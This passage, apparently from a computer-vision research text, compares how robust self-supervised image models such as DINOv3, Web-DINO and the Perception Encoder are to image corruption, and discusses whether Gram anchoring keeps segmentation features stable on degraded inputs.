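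These other differences can matter a lot. Web-DINO, which scales DINOv2's method to 7 billion parameters without curating the data, has a corruption error 11.6 points higher than that of DINOv3, a model of similar size. This gap is three times the difference between iBOT and DINO. The Perception Encoder, which was trained by contrastive matching of images and captions, has a lower error than DINOv2. So at this scale, a masked loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low corruption error.

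Gram anchoring improves segmentation on clean images, but its published ablation does not include ImageNet-C or corrupted segmentation images. *GramLoop* (2026) notes that segmentation with large pretrained models remains sensitive to realistic disturbances. Its method measures how far the similarities between DINOv3's patches drift and uses this to decide when to refine the features. Gram anchoring keeps those similarities stable during training, but they may still change when the input image is degraded.
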